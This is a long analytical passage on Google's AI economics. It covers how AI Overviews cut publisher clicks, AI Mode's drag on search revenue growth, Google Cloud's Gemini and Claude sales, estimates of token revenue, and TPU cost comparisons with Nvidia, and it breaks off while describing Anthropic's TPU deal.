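A randomised experiment avoids the problem because chance decides who sees the summaries. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) describes a two-week field experiment that Agarwal and Sen ran with 1,000 users. AI Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38% and increased searches without a click by 33%, according to *Measuring Google AI Overviews*. Users did not report being more satisfied, which is hard to reconcile with Google's statement that AI Overviews make people happier with their results. The experiment is the best evidence on clicks, but two weeks is too short to show whether people gradually change how often they search.

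Based on the published figures, the increase in searches that Google cites is unlikely to make up for the clicks websites lose on searches that show an AI Overview. If searches rise by 10% and clicks per search fall by 38%, total clicks fall to 68% of their former level (1.10 × 0.62). Searches would have to grow by about 61% to keep total clicks level. Clicks on links inside the summaries would make up only a little of the difference if people clicked them at close to the rate Pew measured.

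The effect also varies between sites. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* found that AI Overviews reduced visits to Wikipedia, which gets more than 130 billion page views a year. The summaries often cite Wikipedia, which could bring it visitors, but they can also answer questions that would have taken people there. The study probably understates the effect on searches that showed a summary, because many of the searches it covered would not have shown one. Other research found that engagement on Reddit rose. Reddit seldom appeared near the top of Google's ordinary results, so it had fewer visits to lose, and AI Overviews cite it heavily. It also has an agreement to share data with Google.

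### The supply of pages

AI answers need new pages to draw on, and someone has to do the work behind those pages, such as testing car seats, attending a council meeting or checking whether a restaurant has closed. Many websites fund this work through advertising or by turning visitors into subscribers, and both depend on visits. If an AI answer satisfies a reader who then doesn't visit the website, the website has paid for the work but Google keeps the reader's attention.

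A hypothetical review site that spends $10,000 a month on testing and earns 2 cents per visit needs 500,000 visits a month to cover its costs. If it gets 600,000, all from searches of the kind that now show an AI Overview, a 38% fall would leave it with 372,000 visits and a monthly loss of $2,560. The owner could test fewer products, charge readers, rely more on payments from manufacturers or close. Each choice would leave Google with fewer independent reviews to summarise. Wikipedia doesn't sell advertising, but it recruits its volunteer editors and many of its donors from its readers, so a fall in visits could hurt it too.

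Individual publishers can do little about this. A site that blocks Google's crawler, the program that copies pages for the index, also disappears from the ordinary results, and Google can usually find the same facts elsewhere. Publishers have complained to regulators, and the European Commission and Britain's competition authority are examining AI Overviews. Google also has reason to worry, because it would have poorer material to summarise. But ChatGPT and other chatbots draw on the same pages, so Google's rivals would share the benefit if it sent publishers more visitors or paid them more. Direct deals like the one with Reddit partly avoid this problem, because the buyer can get access that others lack.

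The evidence so far concerns visits, but it is harder to show that publishers are producing less as a result. Google's ads on other companies' sites and apps offer an indirect sign. Using Alphabet's quarterly filing, Rijo (2026) reports in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* that Google showed 14% fewer of these ads in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. AdSense, which serves websites, shrank, while AdMob, which serves apps, grew. Fewer visits to websites would produce this pattern, but so would publishers moving to another advertising supplier. The price per thousand ads rose 14%, which made up for most of the lost volume.

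### Search revenue and the slowdown

Advertising revenue should benefit if AI answers keep more people on Google, and for a while it seemed to. Search Engine Journal reported that Search revenue growth rose in every quarter of 2025, from 10% in the first to 17% in the last. Pichai (2026), in *Q1 2026 earnings call*, put growth at 19% in early 2026. *Google Search Revenue Growth Eases After A Year Of Acceleration* (Southern, 2026) then reported the first decline in the growth rate, and *Google Says Lower AI Mode Monetization Weighed On Search Growth* (Southern, 2026) reported the second.

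| Quarter | Growth in Search revenue from a year earlier | What Google reported about usage |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 15% | AI Mode queries doubled |
| Q4 2025 | 17% | More Search usage than ever before |
| Q1 2026 | 19% | People returning to Search more |
| Q2 2026 | 17% | Record usage during the World Cup |
| Q3 2026 | 12% | Fastest growth in queries in five years |

An analyst asked on the October earnings call why faster query growth had not led to faster revenue growth. Philipp Schindler, Google's chief business officer, gave several reasons (Ehsan, 2026, *Google Admits Its AI Search Makes Less Money Than Regular Search*). The largest was exchange rates. Retailers in Asia had also cut their advertising after the European Union ended a customs exemption for low-value parcels, and media companies' spending had settled down after the World Cup. Schindler then said that AI Mode had contributed,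 because its queries were growing strongly and earned less than ordinary ones.

Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, pointed out that the comparison with the previous year had also become harder. Measuring growth over two years removes some of this effect. Search revenue was about 31% higher in the second quarter of 2026 than two years earlier (1.12 × 1.17), and about 29% higher in the third quarter (1.15 × 1.12). Two-year growth therefore slowed by two percentage points, while annual growth slowed by five. However, revenue barely grew between the two quarters, from $63.27 billion to $63.35 billion.

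Alphabet's main class of shares fell 12.6% on 29 October, their worst day since the company went public in 2004, according to Rijo. Investors were reacting to other bad news as well as AI Mode. Search revenue had missed analysts' expectations by $1.5 billion, and heavy capital spending meant Alphabet had spent $9 billion more than it took in.

Alphabet's filing shows that the growth came from both more clicks and higher prices. Rijo reports that paid clicks, meaning clicks on advertisements, rose 8% in the third quarter, while the average price per click rose 4%. Together, these increases give growth of 12.3% (1.08 × 1.04), close to the 12% that Alphabet reported.

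The click count and the revenue line, "Google Search & other", are comparable because both cover ads in Gmail, Google Maps and Google Play, the Android app store, as well as Search. Some of the agreement between revenue and clicks multiplied by price is built in, because Alphabet calculates the price per click by dividing the revenue from clicks by their number. The multiplication therefore shows whether the number of clicks or the price per click changed, but it does not prove anything about AI.

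That factor was the volume of paid clicks, which rose 11% over the first nine months of 2026, while the price per click rose 4%. Clicks rose only 8% in the third quarter, so they must have grown by about 12% or 13% in the first half. Price growth was the same in both periods.

This is hard to reconcile with exchange rates being the largest cause. Google charges many advertisers in other currencies, so a stronger dollar should lower the price per click in dollars but not change the number of clicks. Schindler may still be right, because advertisers could have been paying more in their own currencies, which would have hidden the effect, and rounding could hide a percentage point or so. But something also slowed the growth in clicks, and AI Mode is a plausible cause, along with the weaker demand from retailers and media companies.

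Query growth sped up while growth in paid clicks slowed, so queries produced fewer paid clicks on average than they would have on the earlier trend. If queries grew by 15%, for example, 8% more paid clicks would mean a 6% fall in paid clicks per query. The actual change depends on query growth, which Google has not disclosed.

### How well AI Mode earns

Google has never said how much an AI Mode query brings in, but it has been more encouraging about AI Overviews. In Alphabet's *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025), Schindler said that searches with AI Overviews were earning at approximately the same rate as before. Layout helps explain the difference, because an AI Overview sits on a page that still has ordinary results and room for the usual ads, while a conversation in AI Mode replaces that page.

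AI Mode could earn less for three reasons, with different implications for Google. First, its advertising is still new. Google extended AI Mode ads to ten more countries in the week of the October results, according to Rijo, and began showing American users ads later in a conversation. If the newness of the ads is the main cause, revenue per query should rise as Google and its advertisers learn what works.

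AI Mode questions may also be less commercial. Schindler said that many came early in a customer's research, long before a purchase. Someone asking how heat pumps work is worth less to an installer than someone searching for a quote. If AI Mode mostly attracts early research questions, its average revenue per query will be low even if Google loses no revenue on any individual query.

The third explanation, which is worse for Google, is that a written answer may have less room for ads than a list of links, and a user who trusts the recommendation has less reason to click on a competitor's ad. But Pichai says AI Mode queries are about three times as long as ordinary ones. "Waterproof boots for wide feet, under $150" gives an advertiser much more information than "hiking boots", and a shop might pay more for that click. Google's figures do not separate these effects.

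Low earnings per AI Mode query hurt Google only to the extent that those queries replace searches that would have earned more. Search revenue averages roughly 5 cents a search, or somewhat less now that queries have grown. If an AI Mode query earned half of that, 100 of them would bring in $2.50, and the net effect would depend on how many replaced ordinary Google searches.

| Of 100 AI Mode queries, number that replace an ordinary search | AI Mode revenue | Ordinary revenue lost | Net effect before inference costs |
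|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | $2.50 | $4.00 | −$1.50 |
| 50 | $2.50 | $2.50 | $0 |
| 20 | $2.50 | $1.00 | +$1.50 |

Under these assumptions, Google gains only if fewer than half of AI Mode queries replace ordinary ones. More generally, the share of AI Mode queries that replace ordinary searches has to be smaller than AI Mode's revenue per query as a fraction of ordinary search's, by enough to cover the cost of inference. It therefore matters a great deal to Google's finances whether AI Mode adds queries, as Google claims, but evidence for that claim is missing.

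Google has shown no clear sign of pulling back from AI answers in Search. On 30 October a user posted a screenshot of Google's search bar without its AI Mode button, and several outlets reported that Google was testing the button's removal. Rijo found that all the reports traced back to this user, who still had AI Mode in other sessions, and that Search Engine Roundtable, which first covered the post, could not reproduce the change. Google often tests such changes on small groups of users.

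### Arrow's replacement effect

A company that already earns 5 cents from a search has less reason to introduce a product that earns 2.5 cents than a company that earns nothing from search. Economists call this the replacement effect, and Kenneth Arrow described the general principle in 1962. Suppose a monopolist makes $100 million a year from an old product, and a new one would make $120 million but eliminate the old one's sales. The monopolist would gain only $20 million a year, because the other $100 million would only replace its existing profit. A newcomer would gain the full $120 million, so if developing the product costs the equivalent of $50 million a year, only the newcomer will develop it.

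Pedro Dias applied the idea to Google in an October 2026 essay, "Nothing Is On Fire At Google". The company's history offers some support. In 2022 it had a chatbot comparable to ChatGPT but held it back, partly because complete answers would give people less reason to click on ads. OpenAI and Anthropic had no search advertising to lose. If AI Mode does earn less per query, Google is worse off than Arrow's monopolist, whose new product made more money than the old one.

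But Arrow's comparison assumes that the monopolist keeps its old profits if it does nothing, and a firm facing entry may not keep them. Suppose that a rival's version of the new product would cut the monopolist's profit from $100 million to $30 million, and that matching the rival would leave it with $70 million. Introducing the product would make the monopolist $30 million worse off than before, but $40 million better off than if it held back. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery extended this reasoning in 1982, showing that a monopolist can have more to gain from keeping a rival out than the rival has from getting in, because competition between the two reduces their combined profit. Google could not keep OpenAI out, since ChatGPT already had a large audience, but it could still try to limit how much profit it lost.

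Competition from ChatGPT reduces the number of AI Mode queries that replace an ordinary Google search (see the table above). If ChatGPT didn't exist, almost everyone who uses AI Mode would otherwise have used ordinary Search, and Google would lose revenue on each query. Because ChatGPT is available, some of them would have taken the question there instead, earning Google nothing. If AI Mode earns half as much per query as ordinary Search, Google breaks even on revenue once half of AI Mode's queries would otherwise have gone elsewhere. The real threshold is probably lower, because a person who leaves for one question may take later ones to ChatGPT as well. In the Bing experiment, many people who switched search engines for what was meant to be a short time kept using the new one.

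The two arguments fit different periods. Before ChatGPT, Google could reasonably expect to keep its search profits whether or not it released a chatbot, so it waited. Since then it has taken AI Mode to a billion users while admitting that the queries earn less, which suggests it expected to lose those users otherwise. Google still showed some hesitation in September 2025, when Logan Kilpatrick, a product manager, wrote that AI Mode would become the default form of Search. Two days later he said he had not meant that it would replace the main version.

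Google can also choose differently for different queries. It loses almost no ad revenue by answering a question about the boiling point of milk, which few advertisers want, and it could keep a page of ads for "car insurance quotes". By Arrow's argument, Google should be slowest to change the searches that earn the most, which would give chatbots their best chance to compete on those searches. Google's criteria for showing AI Overviews are secret, so outsiders would have to test this by comparing how often summaries appear on similarly worded searches that differ in value to advertisers.

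## Selling inference to customers Google Cloud already has

Businesses pay for inference directly through Google Cloud, whereas Google has to recover the cost of AI answers in Search through advertising. Google Cloud is the division that rents out computing and sells business software, and many of its customers kept data or ran programs there long before they wanted generative AI. If already being customers makes them more likely to choose Gemini, Google can win their business more cheaply than OpenAI or Anthropic can.

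### What an existing contract saves

Suppose a bank wants a model to sort customer complaints. If it buys from a new supplier, its lawyers have to negotiate a contract, and its security staff have to find out where the supplier will keep the complaints, for how long, and who can read them. Engineers then have to connect the supplier's system to the bank's records and make sure employees can't use the model to get at files they aren't allowed to open. All this can take months, and the bank doesn't learn whether the model sorts complaints well until it's done.

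If the complaints are already in Google's cloud, the bank has done most of this work. An engineer can turn on Gemini, apply the bank's existing access rules and have the charge added to the monthly bill. The staff know Google's tools. Google also saves money because it already has a salesperson who deals with the bank.

These savings matter most for small projects. Suppose it costs the bank $100,000 in staff time to approve a new supplier, and the project will use $50,000 of tokens a year. A rival offering the same quality at half the price would save the bank $25,000 a year, so it would take four years to recover the cost of approval. If the project used $10 million of tokens a year, the same discount would cover that cost in about a week. Heavy users of AI therefore have much more reason to shop around, and once they have approved a second supplier, their small projects can use it too.

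Large customers often promise a cloud company a minimum amount of spending in return for a discount. If a bank has committed to $10 million this year but expects to use only $8 million, it must pay the other $2 million anyway. Up to $2 million of Gemini use would then cost it nothing extra, so OpenAI would be competing with a price of zero. But if the bank is on course to spend $15 million, the commitment has no effect on its next purchase, because it would pay extra for tokens from either company.

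Already storing a customer's data gives Google only a small price advantage, at least for text. A trillion tokens is about 750 billion words, or some 4,500 gigabytes. If Google charged 10 cents a gigabyte to send data out of its cloud, moving that text to another company's model would cost $450. Processing it would cost $500,000 at 50 cents per million tokens. Setting up the permissions and connections again would be a much bigger obstacle than the transfer.

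### Tokens, subscriptions and rented computing

Google Cloud sells AI in three main forms, and an existing customer relationship probably helps it sell some more than others. One is tokens, which Google prices by the million. A customer's programmers write an application, such as a travel company's booking assistant, that sends requests to Gemini through an API. Existing customers have less approval and billing work to do, but the application uses Google only for the model's answers, so the programmers can switch it to another model fairly easily.

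Google also sells Gemini as software for employees. It has built Gemini into Workspace and offers a separate platform, Gemini Enterprise, for building agents, connecting them to internal systems and controlling what they do. Thomas Kurian, head of Google Cloud, told investors in September that customers could audit their agents and cap their budgets, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies*. Customers who already keep their email and documents in Workspace have a clearer reason to choose Google here, because Gemini can search those files without the customer having to give another supplier access.

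The third form is rented computing, in which customers pay for time on Google's chips and run any model, including their own. Some of the largest customers are AI developers such as Anthropic, which care about the chips' price, speed and availability and very little about whether their staff already use Google Docs. Since the second quarter of 2026, Google has also counted sales of complete TPU systems to outside companies as Cloud revenue.

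A company that rents chips from Google Cloud may use them to run a competitor's model, so fast growth in Google Cloud's total revenue does not necessarily mean that Gemini sales are growing quickly.

### A year of growth

Google Cloud grew 34% in the year to the third quarter of 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Pichai Says Gemini App Has 650 Million Downloads*. A year later it was growing 103%. The latest backlog and token figures come from *谷歌母公司Alphabet(GOOGL.US)Q3电话会* (2026), a Chinese translation of the October earnings call published on the web portal NetEase (网易).

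| Google Cloud | Q3 2025 | Q3 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly revenue | $15.2 billion | $30.7 billion | 2.0 times |
| Operating income | $3.6 billion | $11.1 billion | 3.1 times |
| Operating margin | 23.7% | 36.2% | up 12.5 points |
| Backlog | $155 billion | $561 billion | 3.6 times |
| Tokens per minute through Google's model APIs | 7 billion | nearly 32 billion | about 4.5 times |

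The operating margin is the share of revenue left after the costs of running the business. Based on Xinhua's figures for 2026 and the revenue a year earlier, each additional dollar of revenue added about 48 cents of operating income. Low selling costs for existing customers would help produce a margin like that, but so would more efficient chips or a shortage of computing, which lets sellers keep prices up. *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026) quotes an analyst who said investors had worried that the margin had peaked in the second quarter. Google expects some pressure on the margin in the fourth quarter because it is renting more computing from other companies to meet demand.

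The backlog is revenue that Google has under contract but has not yet recognised. Google expects to recognise slightly more than 55% of it, or about $309 billion, within two years. That averages about $154 billion a year, a quarter more than Cloud's current annual rate of about $123 billion. Google Cloud could keep growing for two years on contracts it has already signed, provided it can build the capacity and its customers can pay.

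However, these contracts are a poor guide to demand for Gemini. Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026) put the backlog at over $460 billion, nearly double the figure three months earlier. Thousands of ordinary companies are unlikely to have signed more than $200 billion of new contracts in one quarter, so a few very large deals for computing probably account for most of the increase. The backlog then grew more slowly, reaching $514 billion by the middle of the year.

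The backlog also includes TPU hardware, and Google expects most of the hardware revenue in 2027, according to MarketBeat (2026). One hardware customer is Crux AI, a joint venture in which Google holds a minority stake. Rijo found in Alphabet's quarterly filing that Crux AI accounted for $16.8 billion of the company's $567.7 billion total backlog, which included businesses other than Cloud.

### What existing customers buy

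Google's best evidence on existing customers comes from July 2026, when Pichai said that they were exceeding their spending commitments by more than 50%. On average, a customer that had committed to spend $10 million was spending more than $15 million. The excess had grown since the previous quarter.

But this also weakens one reason to expect them to favour Gemini. A commitment makes Gemini free only for a customer that would otherwise fall short of it. Customers who are already 50% over have no commitment left to use up, so they pay for every additional token. The 50% is an average, so some customers may still be below their minimum, and others may want to spend more with Google this year to negotiate a better discount next year. Pichai also did not say what the extra money was for, and it could have gone on Gemini, storage or rented chips.

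Figures on AI purchases are more direct. In October 2026, Kurian said that companies using Gemini Enterprise in the third quarter of 2025 had since more than quadrupled their spending (Haranas, 2026, *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’*). Cloud's total revenue only doubled over the same period. These companies evidently found uses for the product, although quadrupling is easier for those that began with a small trial.

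Google also reports how many customers pass certain very high token thresholds. Nearly 500 each processed more than a trillion tokens in the year to July 2026. By October, more than 2,600 had used at least 100 billion in a year, up from just over 2,000 in July, and about 75 had used at least 10 trillion. These quantities are easier to judge as annual bills, shown here at two assumed average prices.

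| Tokens used in a year | Customers at or above this level | Bill at $0.50 per million | Bill at $2 per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | More than 2,600 (October) | $50,000 | $200,000 |
| 1 trillion | Nearly 500 (July) | $500,000 | $2 million |
| 10 trillion | About 75 (October) | $5 million | $20 million |

A customer that uses 100 billion tokens may be spending less on them than it pays one programmer. For such a customer, the trouble of approving another supplier could easily outweigh the savings from a lower price. The 75 largest customers could save millions of dollars a year by switching to a cheaper model, and they can afford staff to compare models continually. Google is therefore likely to find it easiest to keep the customers who bring in the least token revenue.

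Pichai said in July that Google was also winning new customers at more than twice the rate of a year earlier. Some of them may have come for Gemini and then bought storage and databases, rather than the other way around. A company that first came for Gemini in January would count as an existing customer by July, so high spending by existing customers does not prove that an older relationship led to it.

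Nearly 90% of the Fortune 100, the hundred largest American companies by revenue, use Gemini Enterprise. Google has about 15% of the world's cloud revenue, so many of these companies probably do most of their cloud business with Amazon or Microsoft. That suggests Google can sell AI well beyond the companies that mainly use Google Cloud. It may be selling very little to some of the Fortune 100, since a company with one small project counts the same as one that has given Gemini to every employee.

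### How much of the growth comes from tokens

Google does not report its revenue from tokens separately, but multiplying the number of tokens customers use by the average price gives a rough estimate. At 32 billion tokens a minute, customers would use about 16.8 quadrillion (16.8 million billion) in a year, which is 32 billion × 525,600 minutes.

That average depends on the mix of work. Developers usually charge more for the tokens a model writes than for those it reads. If a model costs $1 per million tokens read and $6 per million written, and an application reads ten tokens for each one it writes, the average is about $1.45 per million. Small models are much cheaper than flagship ones, and large customers get discounts. Pichai said in July that there was "tons of demand" for Flash, Google's line of cheaper models, which should pull the average down.

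At an average price of $0.50 per million tokens, 16.8 quadrillion tokens would bring in about $8.4 billion a year, and at $2 they would bring in about $33.6 billion. Cloud's third-quarter revenue was equivalent to about $123 billion a year, so tokens would account for between about 7% and 27% of it. Both percentages are a little too high because Google gave the token rate in late October, after a quarter in which use had grown 40%, while the revenue figure covers July to September.

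The same method applies to growth. Customers were using 25 billion more tokens a minute than a year earlier, and Cloud's annualized revenue had risen by about $62 billion.

| Average price per million tokens | Added token revenue, annual rate | Share of Cloud's growth |
|---|---|---|
| $0.50 throughout | $6.6 billion | 11% |
| $2 throughout | $26.3 billion | 42% |
| Falling from $2 to $1 | $9.5 billion | 15% |

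Token sales could explain all of the growth only if tokens sold for an average of about $4.70 per million, which is hard to believe when so many customers want the cheaper models. Most of the growth must have come from other sources. Rented computing is probably the largest, but Google does not report it separately from storage, databases, security software and subscriptions. Kurian said that sales of TPU systems were also "a meaningful contributor", but that growth was very strong even without them.

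Token revenue understates what Gemini is worth to Google Cloud. Kurian pointed out that customers who build agents also buy computing for the agents' tasks, storage for their memories and databases for the information they work from. If an agent uses $100 of tokens and $40 of these other services, Google takes in $140. Customers would have bought some of the other services anyway, but they will usually need more once they start using agents.

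### Google's share of business spending on models

Google does not lead in sales of models to businesses, which suggests that its existing customer relationships are not a decisive advantage. Ramzanali and Thayer cite an estimate that Google had 21% of API revenue, which put it third, behind Anthropic and OpenAI. According to PPC Land, the estimate came from the venture-capital firm Menlo Ventures, which published it on 9 December 2025. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic and benefits from a ranking in which Anthropic does well, which is a reason for caution about the exact shares. But the estimate would have to be badly wrong for Google to be the leader.

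The estimate is also a year old. Google was processing 10 billion tokens a minute in the last quarter of 2025 and more than three times as many by October 2026. Its share of revenue will have risen only if it grew faster than Anthropic and OpenAI did, and Google's figures alone aren't enough to tell whether it did.

Google looks stronger when measured by tokens instead of dollars. In October 2025 the analyst Holger Mueller compared its 7 billion tokens a minute with the 6 billion that OpenAI had reported, in comments to SiliconANGLE (2025). If Google handled slightly more tokens than OpenAI but earned less from them, it must have charged less per token on average. That would fit with its customers using cheaper models for simpler work. The comparison is approximate because the companies may count tokens differently and Menlo's estimate is unaudited.

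A 21% share is consistent with existing relationships helping Google a great deal or not at all. Suppose, based on PPC Land's figure for Google's share of cloud revenue, that Google's cloud customers account for 15% of business spending on models and everyone else for 85%, and that each company uses only one cloud. If both groups spent 21% of their model budgets on Gemini, Google's overall share would be 21% and the relationship would make no difference. But if everyone else spent only 15% on Gemini, Google's own customers would have to spend 55% on it for the overall share to remain 21% (0.15 × 55% + 0.85 × 15% = 21%).

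In the first case, Gemini would sell just as well if Google had no cloud customers. In the second, a Google Cloud customer is almost four times as willing to spend on Gemini as other companies are, so every customer that Google Cloud wins is valuable to the model business. Telling the two cases apart requires spending figures for each group, ideally for companies of similar size and industry that chose their cloud before generative AI existed.

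### Selling a rival's model

Google Cloud also sells Anthropic's Claude, which competes with Gemini. Customers can use both models under the same contract and pay for them on the same bill. They can also get Claude from Anthropic directly or from Amazon's cloud, so if Google refused to sell it, a customer might go to Amazon for Claude and later move other work there.

Suppose an agent uses $100 of tokens and $40 of other cloud services, and Google keeps an assumed 20% commission when it sells another company's model. These figures leave out Google's own costs.

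| The customer's choice | Google's revenue from the model | Google's revenue from other services | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini from Google Cloud | $100 | $40 | $140 |
| Claude from Google Cloud | $20 | $40 | $60 |
| Claude from another cloud | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Google would rather sell Gemini, but selling Claude is much better than losing the customer. The gap between the first two rows is smaller than it looks, because Google pays for the inference when it sells Gemini, while Anthropic pays Google for some of the computing Claude uses.

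The arrangement protects Google Cloud more than it protects Gemini. A bank that buys Claude through Google avoids much of the same legal and technical work as one that buys Gemini. Within Google's cloud, Gemini therefore has little advantage over Claude beyond its quality, price and connections to products such as Workspace. Kurian presented choice as a selling point in September, saying customers could use "the right model for the right task" and did not always have to pay for the most expensive one.

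Google earns Cloud revenue when it sells Claude, but the 32 billion tokens a minute cover only Google's own models. An estimate of market share by model would normally credit the spending on Claude to Anthropic. Google Cloud could therefore have an excellent year in AI while Gemini lost ground among its customers.

### How easily customers can move

Many companies now use several models instead of one and connect to them through a router, a program that sits between their applications and the models. The router estimates how hard each request is, checks the prices and passes the request to a suitable model. If that model is slow or unavailable, the router tries another. Because each application connects only to the router, programmers can add or remove models without rewriting the application.

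A router can save a company a lot of money. If 80% of its tokens go to a model that costs $0.50 per million and 20% to one that costs $5, the average is $1.40 per million, compared with $5 for using the expensive model for everything. Google may gain from this because it has good cheap models. But it can also lose the work as soon as a competitor cuts its price, even if the customer has a storage contract with Google.

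Moving still takes some effort. Instructions that work well with Gemini may work badly with Claude, so a careful company tests a new model on its own tasks before sending it real work. It also has to approve each supplier, unless it can get the models through a cloud it already uses. The Charles River Associates paper found that business users of AI were already using several providers, so many of them have already done this testing and approval and can easily shift work between those providers.

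Even customers that rent chips have some freedom to switch providers. Pichai said in July that Google's software supported PyTorch and vLLM, two widely used programs for building and running models, so that customers could move work between Google's chips and the graphics processors that most other clouds offer. This makes it easier for companies to move to Google or to leave it.

Price cuts limit what Google can earn from the customers it keeps. If the price of a token halves, a customer has to use twice as many for Google's revenue to stay the same. So far, use has been growing fast enough for that. If growth slowed, customers' spending commitments would matter more. A customer that committed to spend $10 million when tokens cost $2 per million expected to use 5 trillion of them. At $1 per million, it would have to use 10 trillion to spend the same amount. It might stay with Google to avoid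 wasting the money, but it would probably commit to less at renewal.

The shortage of computing capacity has made it hard to tell how loyal Google's customers are. A company that wants to move a large amount of work can do so only if another supplier has spare chips, and a company that comes to Google may have chosen it only because it had capacity. According to 网易's translation of the October call, Pichai said that use of Gemini 4 Argon was growing rapidly but that limited computing capacity was holding it back. Customers will be able to choose more freely once supply catches up with demand.

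Agents could make it harder for competitors to win customers away from Google. An agent that handles insurance claims needs access to policies, payment systems and a record of what it has already done, while a chatbot that only answers questions needs few such connections. Once a company has built these in Gemini Enterprise, rebuilding them with another supplier could take months. Replacing only the model is much easier, and the company can switch to Claude without leaving Google where Google's platform offers it.

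## Google's own chips: costs, spending and computing sold to rivals

Google was short of computing in 2026, but it had been using its own chip, the TPU, for a decade. It began work on the chip in 2013, when it realised that it would otherwise need twice as many data centres to offer AI at any scale. The TPU went into production in 2016, according to *TPUv7* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025). The three write for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells estimates of chip costs. Owning the design could make each answer cheaper to produce for Google than for a company that buys its chips from Nvidia.

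### Where the savings come from

Nvidia's prices include a large profit. Google also pays a supplier's profit on its TPUs, because it gets them through Broadcom, another chip company. Patel and colleagues describe Broadcom's margin as hefty but well below Nvidia's, which Nvidia also charges on the processors, networking and cables in a complete system.

If an answer costs 1 cent to produce on an outside supplier's chips, and hardware makes up 60% of that cost, with the rest going to electricity, buildings and staff, then the hardware sells for 0.60 cents. If the supplier keeps 70% of that price as its margin, the hardware costs 0.18 cents to make.

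| Who supplies the chip | Hardware | Everything else | Cost of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside supplier with a 70% margin | 0.60¢ | 0.40¢ | 1.00¢ |
| Own design, no supplier's margin at all | 0.18¢ | 0.40¢ | 0.58¢ |
| Own design, partner with a 40% margin | 0.30¢ | 0.40¢ | 0.70¢ |
| The same, but the chip is 10% slower | 0.33¢ | 0.44¢ | 0.78¢ |

Under these assumptions, a partner's margin and a slightly slower chip cut the saving from 42% to 22%. Google also has to pay its chip designers. If a new generation costs $2 billion to design, that adds $4,000 to each chip when Google makes 500,000 of them, but only $500 when it makes 4 million. A small developer could easily lose money by designing its own chips.

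Designing chips and models together can save more. A TPU multiplies numbers in a grid of 256 by 256 cells. If part of a model is only 128 numbers wide, half the grid is wasted multiplying by zero. According to *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, 2026), Meta's Llama 3 8B can use at most half the grid in one important step. OpenAI's gpt-oss can use a quarter. Nvidia's chips work on smaller blocks and waste much less on such models. Google can choose dimensions for Gemini that fill the grid, but so can any other developer that plans to use TPUs. Anthropic employs former Google engineers who know the chips well.

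Google can also share chips between products. If Search needed 100,000 chips by day and 40,000 at night, while less urgent work for Cloud customers needed 40,000 by day and 100,000 at night, one company could handle both with 140,000 chips. Two separate companies would need 200,000. Google's actual advantage from sharing is probably smaller, because real demand won't balance this evenly and companies that only develop models can use their idle chips for training.

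### Ironwood against Nvidia's chips

Ironwood, the seventh generation, is the main TPU for which independent figures exist. In November 2025, Patel and colleagues estimated that it cost Google about 44% less per chip to own and run than Nvidia's GB200. Ironwood's peak speed was about 10% lower, so the saving per calculation was nearer 38%. Google adds a margin when it rents Ironwood out, so customers would save less, paying up to 30% less than for a GB200.

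Those were estimates from specifications and prices. Ibarra and colleagues, also at SemiAnalysis, published the first outside tests of Ironwood in September 2026. They ran Qwen3.5, a large open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on Ironwood and on Nvidia's B200 and B300, and divided each chip's estimated hourly cost by the tokens it processed. The costs below are in cents per million tokens, counting both input and output tokens. The Google column and the Nvidia figures in the first row are calculated from the published hourly cost and percentages.

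| Speed for each user | Ironwood, cost to Google | Ironwood, cost to an outside buyer | Nvidia B200 | Nvidia B300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens a second | 3.1¢ | 3.6¢ | 5.4¢ | 7.0¢ |
| 100 tokens a second | 15.4¢ | 18.1¢ | 22.2¢ | 27.6¢ |

Compared with the B200, Google saves 43% at the slower speed and 31% at the faster one. At 20 tokens a second, outside buyers save 1.8 cents per million tokens, about three quarters of what Google saves. If Anthropic can buy TPUs on these terms, the chip gives Google a clear cost advantage over companies that use only Nvidia and a much smaller one over Anthropic.

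The tests also favoured Ironwood in some ways. Google's engineers helped to tune the software and had concentrated on Qwen3.5, the model tested. The comparison also used 8-bit numbers. Nvidia's chips can work with 4-bit numbers, which is faster but loses some quality. Ironwood has no hardware for this, and Nvidia keeps its lead there. At the cheapest setting, users waited 5.4 seconds for the first token on Ironwood, against 3.8 on the B200 and 2.4 on the B300. Nvidia's GB300 racks, which connect 72 chips, performed about 30% better per dollar over part of the range when they used separate chips for reading the prompt and writing the answer. Google does this for Gemini, but the software for outside customers could not yet do it well.

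In *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (2026), Ibarra, Shan and Nishball estimated that Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of chips, costs $3.57 per chip-hour, nearly twice as much as the GB200. But when the cloud company CoreWeave ran an older model on a pre-production Rubin rack, tokens cost about two thirds as much as on the GB200 at moderate speeds and a third as much at high speeds. Google's competing eighth generation has one chip for training and another, the TPU 8i, for inference. Pichai says the new chips offer "strong price performance", but he gave no figures.

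The cost reductions Google reports for Gemini and AI Mode don't show whether its own chips cost less to use than Nvidia's, because better software or a smaller model could produce the same savings on Nvidia's chips.

TPUs may have lowered costs for companies that don't use them. Patel and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had saved about 30% on its Nvidia chips before installing any TPUs, because Nvidia had to compete for its business. They thought Nvidia preferred to invest in its customers rather than openly cut prices, which has much the same effect on what customers pay.

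### Renting and selling TPUs

Google has rented TPUs to Cloud customers since 2018, but for years it used most of them itself. The largest change came in October 2025, when Google and Anthropic confirmed a deal for about a million Ironwood chips. Patel and colleagues estimated that Anthropic would buy 400,000 of them from Broadcom in finished racks for about $10 billion ($25,000 per chip) and rent the other 600,000 through Google Cloud for about $42 billion ($70,000 per chip). The rental price also covers the building, the power and the staff who keep the machines running.

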